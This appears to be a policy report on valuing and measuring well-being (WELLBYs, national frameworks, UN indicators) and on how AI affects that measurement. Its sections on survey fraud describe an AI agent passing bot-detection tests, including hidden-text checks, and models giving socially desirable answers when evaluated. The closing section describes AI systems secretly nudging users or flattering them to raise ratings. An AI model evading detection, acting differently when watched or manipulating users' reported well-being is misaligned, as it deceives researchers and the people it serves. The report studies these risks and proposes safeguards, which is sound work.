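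Even a good trial would leave a wide range of estimates. If the plausible fall ran from 0.1 to 0.5 points, the loss would be between 400 and 2,000 WELLBYs, worth from £4 million (the smallest loss at the low price) to £32 million (the largest at the high price). The loss would still belong in the calculation, even though a critic could fairly call that range too wide to decide anything. Leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero, which the trial would have ruled out.

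### Counting each harm once

HM Treasury repeatedly warns officials against double counting. If the call-centre system made some staff depressed, officials could count the lost QALYs or the lost life satisfaction, but not both, because life satisfaction already reflects depression. They could add the employer's sick-leave costs and, if the estimate of 0.3 held income constant, any lost pay. If a worker quit and became unemployed, officials would stop counting the loss from the bad job and start counting the loss from unemployment.

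HM Treasury's example assumes that a year of unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, beyond the effect of lost income, and values this at £5,980. It puts the income gain for a young person on benefits who finds a job at £25,094, after giving extra weight to income gained by poorer people. Well-being is thus less than a fifth of the total benefit. At £77,000 per WELLBY it would be more than half, so the disputed price determines whether income or well-being is the larger benefit.

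The Green Book could also lead officials to understate the harm from job losses. It tells them to assume that anyone a project hires would otherwise have been working somewhere else. By the same logic, call-centre staff who lost their jobs would soon find new ones, so the appraisal would leave out most of the harm. That assumption is sensible for a single project in a healthy economy, but it would be badly wrong if every call centre were installing the same system in the same year. Officials could raise this problem, since the guide also asks them to assess the wider social effects of redundancy, though they would have to argue against the default.

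### Does it matter who gains?

HM Treasury gives a WELLBY the same monetary value whoever receives it. It defends this as fair, and it is fairer than willingness to pay, under which a banker's evening off counts for more than a cleaner's. But a point of life satisfaction also counts the same for someone at 3 on the scale as for someone at 8. If the AI system lowered life satisfaction by 0.3 points for each of 2,000 miserable call handlers and raised it by 0.4 for each of 2,000 contented managers, the appraisal would record a gain. The calculation also assumes that the steps along the scale are equal and that people use the scale in the same way. HM Treasury states both assumptions openly, but they are only roughly true.

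For money, the UK government has a partial answer. Officials can multiply a group's gains and losses by

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

When officials weight a policy's effects by income, a pound for a group with half the national median income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound for a group at the median, and a pound for a group with double the median counts about 0.4 times as much. Officials have to show the results with and without the weights. There is no equivalent weight for people with low life satisfaction. A simple remedy would be to report how many people's life satisfaction a policy lowers to 4 or below, the threshold the OECD already recommends for national statistics.

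### A real valuation: floods and sewage

HM Treasury works through one real case, a study of flooding that Anglian Water, a water company in the east of England, commissioned in 2018 for a review of its prices. The researchers matched answers from the national well-being survey with flood records and compared the victims with other customers. Sewage inside the home lowered life satisfaction by 0.51 points for six months. HM Treasury later applied the WELLBY price to these results and compared them with what customers had said they would pay to reduce the risk.

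| Value per property | From life satisfaction | From willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

HM Treasury suggests that the life satisfaction figures are higher because they come from people who had been through a flood, while the other survey asked customers to imagine one. Similarly, people who only imagine having an AI supervisor may underestimate how much it would bother them.

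For one person, 0.51 points for six months comes to about £3,300. Most of the £145,220 must therefore come from later steps in the calculation, probably from counting neighbours as well, but HM Treasury leaves those steps to the company's own study. The researchers also admitted that something other than the floods might explain part of the difference. Since a company commissioned the work before the WELLBY had an official price, it is evidence that analysts can use the method on real records, but not that the method has changed a minister's mind.

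### What changed in 2026

The February 2026 edition of the Green Book kept the WELLBY and still refers officials to the 2021 guidance for its monetary value. It stresses that analysts should estimate how something affects life satisfaction from how people's satisfaction varies with their circumstances, not by asking them how much it has affected them. This rules out surveys that ask people whether AI has been good for their lives.

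The guide also tells officials not to use changes in GDP to choose between options, because most projects are too small to affect the national economy noticeably. Growth can still be the reason for a project. A minister could back a public AI programme to raise productivity, but officials would then compare versions of it by their total value to society, including health, the environment and well-being. So GDP has less influence on individual decisions in the UK than its news coverage suggests.

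These rules cover public spending and regulation, so no one has to count the WELLBYs gained or lost when a bank or supermarket puts AI in its own call centre.

On 23 June 2026, a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the well-being guidance. According to the official record, Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she replied that the new Green Book "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing", but she did not commit to updating the guidance. She then talked about investment outside London and the south-east. When asked to meet a parliamentary group on well-being economics, she offered a meeting with another minister.

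Still, Labour has kept the WELLBY, which the Treasury introduced under the Conservatives. Technical rules may last longer than political programmes because officials can keep using them whoever is in power, though we can't infer from this how often they do.

### Well-being budgets in New Zealand

In 2019, New Zealand's Labour-led government, under Jacinda Ardern, presented what it called a Wellbeing Budget. Ministers who wanted new money had to explain how it would serve five priorities, which included mental health and child poverty. The largest single result was a NZ$1.9 billion package for mental health. A 2020 law required governments to state their well-being objectives at budget time and the Treasury to report on the nation's well-being at least every four years.

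Money did go to mental health, but the new method may not have been the reason. In 2018 a public inquiry had called for much better services, and a government that agreed could have paid for them in an ordinary budget. The priorities also applied mainly to new spending, which is a small part of any budget, so most of the money continued to go where it had gone the year before.

After Labour lost New Zealand's 2023 election, the new National-led coalition dropped the "Wellbeing Budget" label and called its 2025 budget the Growth Budget. The 2020 law did little to protect the well-being approach, because it required governments to have well-being objectives but didn't specify what they should be. A government could comply by naming faster growth as its route to well-being.

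### A legal duty in Wales

Wales put its framework into law from the start. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to work towards seven goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, and to consider people not yet born. An independent commissioner can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them.

The best-known test of the Act was a plan for a new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport. The Welsh government under Carwyn Jones wanted the road and argued that it was compatible with the Act, but the commissioner disagreed. In June 2019 Jones's successor, Mark Drakeford, rejected the scheme because of its cost and the damage it would do to wetlands, even though the planning inspector had supported it.

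This is a clearer example than New Zealand's of a large decision going the way a well-being law favoured. But the two leaders, from the same party, reached opposite conclusions under the same Act, so the Act can't have settled the matter. It probably contributed by giving the road's opponents an official ally and a legal argument. These would also be useful in a dispute over, say, a data centre, but their effect depends on how receptive the decision-maker is.

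### Other national frameworks

Other countries have looser arrangements. Canada's federal budgets come with an assessment of how new measures affect people's quality of life. Australia began tracking 50 well-being indicators in 2023, in a framework called *Measuring What Matters*, but no rule ties spending to them. Bhutan's constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for "Gross National Happiness", and officials have screened proposed policies for their effects on it. They reportedly turned against joining the World Trade Organization after one such screening.

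An independent expert group that reported to the United Nations in May 2026 conceded that earlier attempts to move beyond GDP have had limited political influence. It blamed the appeal of a single familiar number, the place of GDP in laws and financial rules, and the confusing variety of alternatives. It argued that well-being measures achieve "durable traction" when governments build them into budgets and routine administration. Its examples included New Zealand, Bhutan, Ireland, Italy and the UK, but it offered no figures for how much spending changed in any of them. New Zealand is an odd example of durability, because its well-being budgets ended with the government that introduced them.

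### The United Nations' 31 indicators

The UN group proposes 31 indicators for every country to publish alongside GDP. Many countries already collect the data for close to half of them, because those indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
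| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Share of wealth owned by the richest 1 percent |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, natural resources |

Few indicators in the set measure subjective well-being. One is life satisfaction, measured with Gallup's ladder question. Another is loneliness, though the group classifies it under social cohesion. The figures on discrimination, safety after dark, trust and satisfaction with public services also come from people's own reports. The set doesn't measure meaning, and loneliness is its only measure of how people felt yesterday. A country whose citizens had become bored and aimless could therefore do well on nearly every indicator.

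The data on life satisfaction come from Gallup, a private company, and the group wants governments to run their own surveys. Gallup covers more than 140 countries a year, more than many of the official sources cover. Only 18 percent of countries have figures on satisfaction with public services, and for several other indicators the latest numbers are two to four years old. Governments publish GDP every quarter, which is one reason ministers pay attention to it.

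AI is part of the United Nations group's case for change. The group called judging AI by GDP alone "myopic" because AI could bring much faster productivity growth at the same time as mass unemployment and new kinds of weapons. GDP would record the growth but could miss most of the harm. The group thinks AI will probably affect every area of its framework, and it expects the indicators to need revision. It already considers its measure of digital skills inadequate because the measure doesn't show who benefits from new technology and who bears the risks.

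The group asked governments to set up national versions of the list by 2027 and to use them in budgets and cost-benefit analysis. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, according to the United Nations (2026). The group also wants international lenders to look beyond GDP when they classify countries and decide which ones get cheap loans. This may be the most important recommendation for poorer countries, since their access to cheap loans would depend partly on the new measures.

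None of this is binding yet. Talks between states opened on 7 May 2026, when delegates broadly welcomed the report but worried about missing data and the cost of collecting more. More than 160 governments and organisations sent comments over the summer. A September paper summing up the discussion found wide support for a limited set of comparable indicators with room for national additions, but continuing disagreement over whether to have a headline number. The talks resumed in November, led by Spain and Malaysia, which published a timetable of consultations leading to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

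## What data would show AI's effect on a nation's well-being?

Officials can't include AI's effect on life satisfaction in an appraisal until somebody has measured it, and they can't measure it from the national average. Inflation, elections and epidemics also move the average while AI spreads. Gains and losses can also cancel out. If AI made a third of adults 0.3 points more satisfied and another third 0.3 points less satisfied, the average wouldn't change.

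Serious harm to a small share of people may barely change a national average. American employers attributed 54,836 of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, according to figures collected by Kandasamy (2026) in *GAGI*. If each of those workers lost 0.45 points of life satisfaction, a typical effect of unemployment, the average for some 260 million American adults would fall by about 0.0001 points.

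Comparing people who use AI with people who don't doesn't get around this, because AI also affects people who don't use it. A retired teacher may get fewer calls from her nephew because he now asks a chatbot instead. Economists call such effects spillovers. Imagine a town where half the adults use AI. Each user gains 0.20 points from it, but everyone in the town loses 0.15 because neighbours ask each other for help less often.

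| | Effect of own use | Effect of other people's use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Non-users | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Town average | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

A survey of this town would show AI users to be 0.20 points more satisfied than non-users. One more person who started using AI would gain the same amount, but the town as a whole would be better off without AI.

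### Designs that could isolate the effect

The cheapest improvement would be to add questions about AI to household panels like Germany's, so researchers could compare each person's satisfaction before and after they started using AI. This comparison removes lasting differences between people, such as a cheerful temperament, but not the effect of whatever led them to start. If a man takes up a chatbot in the month his marriage ends, for example, the comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the breakup. Panels also need to add these questions soon, because people who already use AI every day have no "before" score unless they joined the panel before they started.

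People may also describe their own use inaccurately. Anthropic (2025) used an AI to interview 1,250 professionals, and 65 percent said AI's main role was to work with them on tasks rather than do the tasks for them. In the company's records of conversations with Claude, only 47 percent of tasks looked like collaboration. The interviews and the records covered different people, so the gap doesn't prove misreporting, but it would help if panels asked people for permission to link their answers to usage records.

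Employers and public services rarely introduce an AI system everywhere on the same day, which gives researchers a temporary comparison group. If a health service puts an AI assistant in forty clinics in March and forty more in October, the October clinics show what would have happened over the summer without it. This works best if the service draws lots for the order, since managers might otherwise start with their best-run clinics. The comparison ends in October, so it can't show long-run effects. It may also be distorted if staff in the later clinics start worrying about the assistant before it arrives.

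Analysts can also make a serious error if they keep comparing the two groups of clinics after October. Suppose the assistant lowers staff satisfaction by 0.1 points in its first six months and by a total of 0.3 after that. From summer to winter, satisfaction drops by another 0.2 in the March clinics and by 0.1 in the October clinics. An analyst who used the March clinics as the comparison group would wrongly conclude that the assistant had raised satisfaction by 0.1 in the October clinics.

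Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to use AI by assigning it at random. They can offer a random half of volunteers something new, such as an AI tutor, or pay a random half to stop using AI. Offering access measures AI's effect on people who would start using it because someone offered it. In rich countries, this misses many of the keenest users, who already have it. Paying people to stop measures the effect of quitting on people who have already arranged their lives around AI. A student who gives up her chatbot just before an exam may have a terrible fortnight because she never learned to revise without it, but that doesn't show that starting to use it made her better off. Neither kind of experiment measures spillovers, because everyone else carries on as before.

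To measure spillovers, researchers would have to randomise whole towns or workplaces. A government could randomly assign each town to have a new AI service offered to none, a quarter or three-quarters of its adults, then randomly choose which adults get the offer. People without an offer in the three-quarters towns differ from people in the no-offer towns only in how many of their neighbours were offered the service, so the difference in well-being between the two groups is the spillover.

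These experiments would still miss effects that reach every town at once, such as a fall in translators' pay or a change in what people regard as a good life. Nobody can keep free chatbots out of a town either, so the experiments suit particular services better than AI in general.

### How many people would it take?

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d²,

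where SD is the standard deviation of life satisfaction and *d* is the difference researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from 5 percent significance, which limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to one in twenty. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that does exist. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes

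n = 2 × 7.84 × 4 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 6,300 people per group.

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a difference of 0.05 points takes about 25,000 people per group. An effect that small is worth looking for because a 7 percent rise in GDP would, on a generous assumption, add about that much to life satisfaction.

The table shows the smallest difference that researchers could reliably detect if they split various samples into equal halves.

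| Sample | People | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in which Americans gave up AI | 625 | 0.45 |
| Gallup World Poll, one typical country in one year | about 1,000 | 0.35 |
| OECD's minimum for a national survey | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| OECD's preferred size | 5,000 | 0.16 |
| German panel data on workers and AI, average year | about 7,900 | 0.13 |
| UK household survey with well-being questions, 2011–12 | about 165,000 | 0.03 |

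Only the British survey is large enough to detect an effect of 0.05 points, but its size doesn't help explain why AI users and non-users differ. In most countries, one year of Gallup data would be too little to detect even an effect of 0.3 points.

Researchers can reduce the sample they need by asking people about their satisfaction beforehand and adjusting for the answers. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. Krueger and Schkade found a correlation of 0.59 over two weeks, which would reduce the required sample from 6,300 to about 4,100. Over several years the correlation would be lower, so the reduction would be smaller.

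Other practical problems push the numbers back up. If only half the people offered an AI tool use it, a benefit of 0.1 points to users becomes a difference of 0.05 between the groups, and the study needs 25,000 people per group again. Randomising towns is more expensive still, because people in the same town resemble each other. The sample must grow by a factor of

1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × ρ,

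where ρ is the share of the variation in satisfaction that lies between towns. If ρ is 1 percent and researchers survey 100 people in each town, they need about 12,500 people in 125 towns per group to detect 0.1 points. Surveying more people in each town helps only up to a point, because with this ρ they would always need at least 63 towns per group. A university couldn't easily arrange that, but a government that was introducing the service anyway could.

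### One headline number or many indicators?

Even with larger surveys, people would still disagree about what governments should publish. Burger and colleagues want subjective well-being, mainly life satisfaction, to be the headline number. More than 70 percent of OECD countries already publish sets of indicators, but when thirty indicators move in different directions, ministers can pick the ones that suit them. Most sets also mix the conditions for a good life, such as income, with its results, and don't show how much each condition matters. With life satisfaction as the headline number, statisticians could estimate this from people's own answers.

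Burger and colleagues use American women as an example of what experts can miss. Women report being less happy than in the 1970s although the pay gap has narrowed, so a set of indicators that included the pay gap would have shown progress. But a headline number also has limits, because researchers still don't know why women's reported happiness fell, and a government that saw a similar fall during an AI boom wouldn't know what to fix.

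The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Burger and colleagues would publish other indicators beneath the headline measure, including inequality and environmental damage, and they accept that unemployment will usually respond to a policy before life satisfaction does. The other indicators are therefore more useful for spotting AI's effects early, while the headline measure is better for judging whether a mixture of gains and losses has left people better off.

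Adding "happy life years" to the headline measure would better capture the benefits of medical uses of AI. This figure is life expectancy multiplied by average life satisfaction, expressed here as a share of the maximum score. A country with a life expectancy of 80 and an average satisfaction of 7 out of 10 has 80 × 0.7 = 56 happy life years. If AI led to cures that added five years of life at the same level of satisfaction, average satisfaction wouldn't change, but happy life years would rise to 59.5.

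In *Progressing Beyond GDP*, Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to widen the gap between average output and the living standards of ordinary households. These economists, who work with the United Nations, leave subjective measures out of their headline figure because they think finance ministries will accept only hard economic data. Their living standards index has five parts: work opportunities, disposable income, the cost of necessities, economic security and environmental security. They suggest combining it with GDP per head, either weighting the two equally or giving GDP a weight of 0.4 and living standards 0.6.

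The choice between those weights could determine whether AI appears to have helped. Suppose GDP per head and the index both start at 100, and AI raises GDP per head by 7 percent while living standards fall by 5 percent.

- Half and half: (0.5 × 7) − (0.5 × 5) = +1.0
- Weights of 0.4 and 0.6: (0.4 × 7) − (0.6 × 5) = −0.2

If GDP doubled, living standards would have to fall by two-thirds before the second version showed a decline. Samans and colleagues offer the weights as an illustration and don't derive them from evidence about what matters to people. They also include labour productivity in the disposable income part, so a surge in output would raise both halves of the measure even if households received none of it. The index also wouldn't change if AI made people lonelier but not poorer.

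Kandasamy, an independent researcher, proposes a simpler index for monitoring automation:

GDP per head × (1 − Gini coefficient) ÷ consumer prices.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same income to almost 1 when one person has it all. Multiplying average income by 1 minus the Gini gives an index that puts the most weight on the poorest person's income and almost none on the richest person's. This index can still rise when most people lose income. In the earlier example, where AI doubles the total income of ten people but nine of them lose a fifth of their pay, it would rise by 2 percent if prices stayed the same, even though average log income falls.

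The index's treatment of prices is a more serious fault. Kandasamy starts from real GDP, which already excludes price changes, and then divides by consumer prices. He argues that this corrects for differences between the prices of what a country produces and what its households buy, but it removes all consumer inflation a second time, not just the difference. If every price doubled and nothing else changed, the index would halve. He finds that the index has fallen further behind GDP in all the G7 countries since 2022, but those were years of high inflation, so the finding is not evidence about AI.

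### When AI fills in the questionnaire

The measures that rely on surveys assume that the respondents are people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed online surveys coherently and passed his tests for detecting inattentive or automated respondents. According to the abstract reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

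The fact that an agent can do this doesn't show that many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood gave his agent a link to a survey, whereas a real fraudster would also have to get the agent past a survey company's identity checks and keep it undetected for months. The objection is reasonable, though one of them works for Prolific, a survey company, and the journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply.

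In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues released better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms, roughly 100 to 200 on most of them. They kept the five tests that best separated people from machines. One checked for unnaturally fast or even typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Only 2.4 percent of the people surveyed in person failed any of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a version of Amazon's MTurk. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in answers, but the range suggests that Westwood was right to worry about some platforms and his critics were right to defend others.

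An agent built with full knowledge of the detection tests evaded them every time. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so for now cheating this well loses money. That protection will weaken as AI gets cheaper.

A modest number of AI agents answering surveys could ruin a study of AI and well-being. If people average 7 on life satisfaction and agents answer 8, a sample that is one-tenth agents will average 7.1. Researchers would need 12,600 people to detect a real effect of that size, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce the error. The error would also grow as agents spread, which would look like rising satisfaction. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites research showing that language models lean towards socially desirable answers when they infer that somebody is evaluating them, so an upward error is plausible.

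People who use AI heavily are probably also the most likely to let it answer surveys for them, so the error could be concentrated in the group under study. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests approved of this far more than those who passed, and removing them eliminated the significant difference between the MTurk sample and the people interviewed in person.

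People can also use a chatbot to help answer individual questions, which is harder to detect. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Typing a number from 0 to 10 is quicker than asking a chatbot for one, so chatbot use may affect life satisfaction scores less than it affects written answers.

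Household panels that recruit people by address and interview them face to face are the safest option, but also the most expensive. Some researchers hope to save money by estimating national moods from social media posts or Google searches, but AI can distort these estimates too. Posts written with a chatbot partly reflect the chatbot's tone, and when people take their worries to a chatbot instead of a search engine, searches about those worries fall even if nobody feels better.

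### Simulated respondents and AI interviewers

One way to save on surveys would be to have a language model predict how satisfied people are. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models facts about each person, such as income, health, job and country, and compared the models' predictions with the person's own answer. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical formula. The models were least accurate for the least satisfied people, whom a government most needs to identify.

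The models relied too much on what people commonly say about happiness. All four overestimated the harm from unemployment and poor health, and three overestimated the benefit of education, while all four underestimated the benefits of income and of feeling free to choose. They also underestimated the differences between countries. Among people in similar circumstances, actual country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. The models also predicted that extra income would matter about equally in richer and poorer countries, although it matters more in poorer ones.

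In another experiment, the researchers gave the four models made-up findings, for example that hearing unicorn voices affects life satisfaction in one direction and having a dinosaur companion affects it in the opposite direction. Three of the models then adjusted their predictions for in-between situations according to how similar the wording was to that of the made-up findings.

The statistical formula had the advantage of being fitted to data from other people in the same survey, and the models were small and have since been far surpassed. Today's best models would probably make smaller errors. But they would still base their predictions on how satisfaction depended on work, money and companionship in the past, and AI may change that relationship. Losing a job might hurt less, for example, once many people have lost theirs, and researchers could learn this only by asking them.

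Using AI to ask the questions is more promising. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI and trained human interviewers in text chats. The researchers found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, and the AI collected considerably more material per minute. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics such as money and crime with an AI as with a person. If AI interviewers made calls much cheaper, countries that now survey 1,000 people could afford to survey 50,000.

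*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review, recommends AI interviewers for sensitive topics but not for studies where detecting or expressing emotion is central. This limitation matters less for a question answered on a 0 to 10 scale than for a long conversation about grief. Statistical offices would still need to randomly assign people to human or AI interviewers for a while, because a sudden switch to AI could look like a change in well-being, as the move to online surveys can. People might also give more favorable answers about AI to an AI interviewer out of politeness.

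### When the score becomes a target

Once budgets or bonuses depend on a number, the people judged by it have a reason to raise it by any means available. A government could raise reported life satisfaction by moving the question away from questions about politics, or by switching from online forms to telephone calls. Voters might exaggerate their misery to hurt a government they dislike. Burger and colleagues know of no evidence that people do this, but few governments have yet given people much reason to.

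Firms can inflate well-being scores more easily because they choose whom to measure and when. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 800 rate their lives 7 and 200 rate them 4, for an average of 6.4. If the company makes the product less useful to the unhappy 200 and they leave, the average rises to 7 without anybody becoming happier. The company could also ask for ratings right after a flattering conversation. Scores can be inflated without bad intentions too. If engineers automatically select whichever version scores highest, they may end up with one that flatters people or lowers their expectations of life.

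An AI system could be especially good at raising well-being ratings without improving people's circumstances, because it talks to the people being surveyed. An assistant that millions consult every day could nudge them to compare themselves with people worse off, and their ratings might rise while their housing and health stayed the same. Whether that counts as cheating depends partly on one's theory of well-being, since a therapist may do something similar for a patient who asks for help. Doing it secretly to raise a company's score is much harder to defend.

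The best protection against manipulation is to keep the measurement away from anyone who benefits from a high score. An independent statistical office should choose the sample, keep following people who stop using a product, and ask its questions at times the company can't predict. It could also keep a randomly chosen group on the older version of a chatbot, and credit the new version only if ratings rise more among everyone else. To detect manipulated answers, it could check whether higher ratings come with changes that are harder to fake, such as fewer people quitting their jobs or more time with friends. Burger and colleagues suggest that governments set targets for the conditions of a good life instead of for satisfaction. That would reduce the temptation to manipulate the answers, but officials can game those targets too, for example by moving unemployed people onto training courses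 to lower the unemployment rate.
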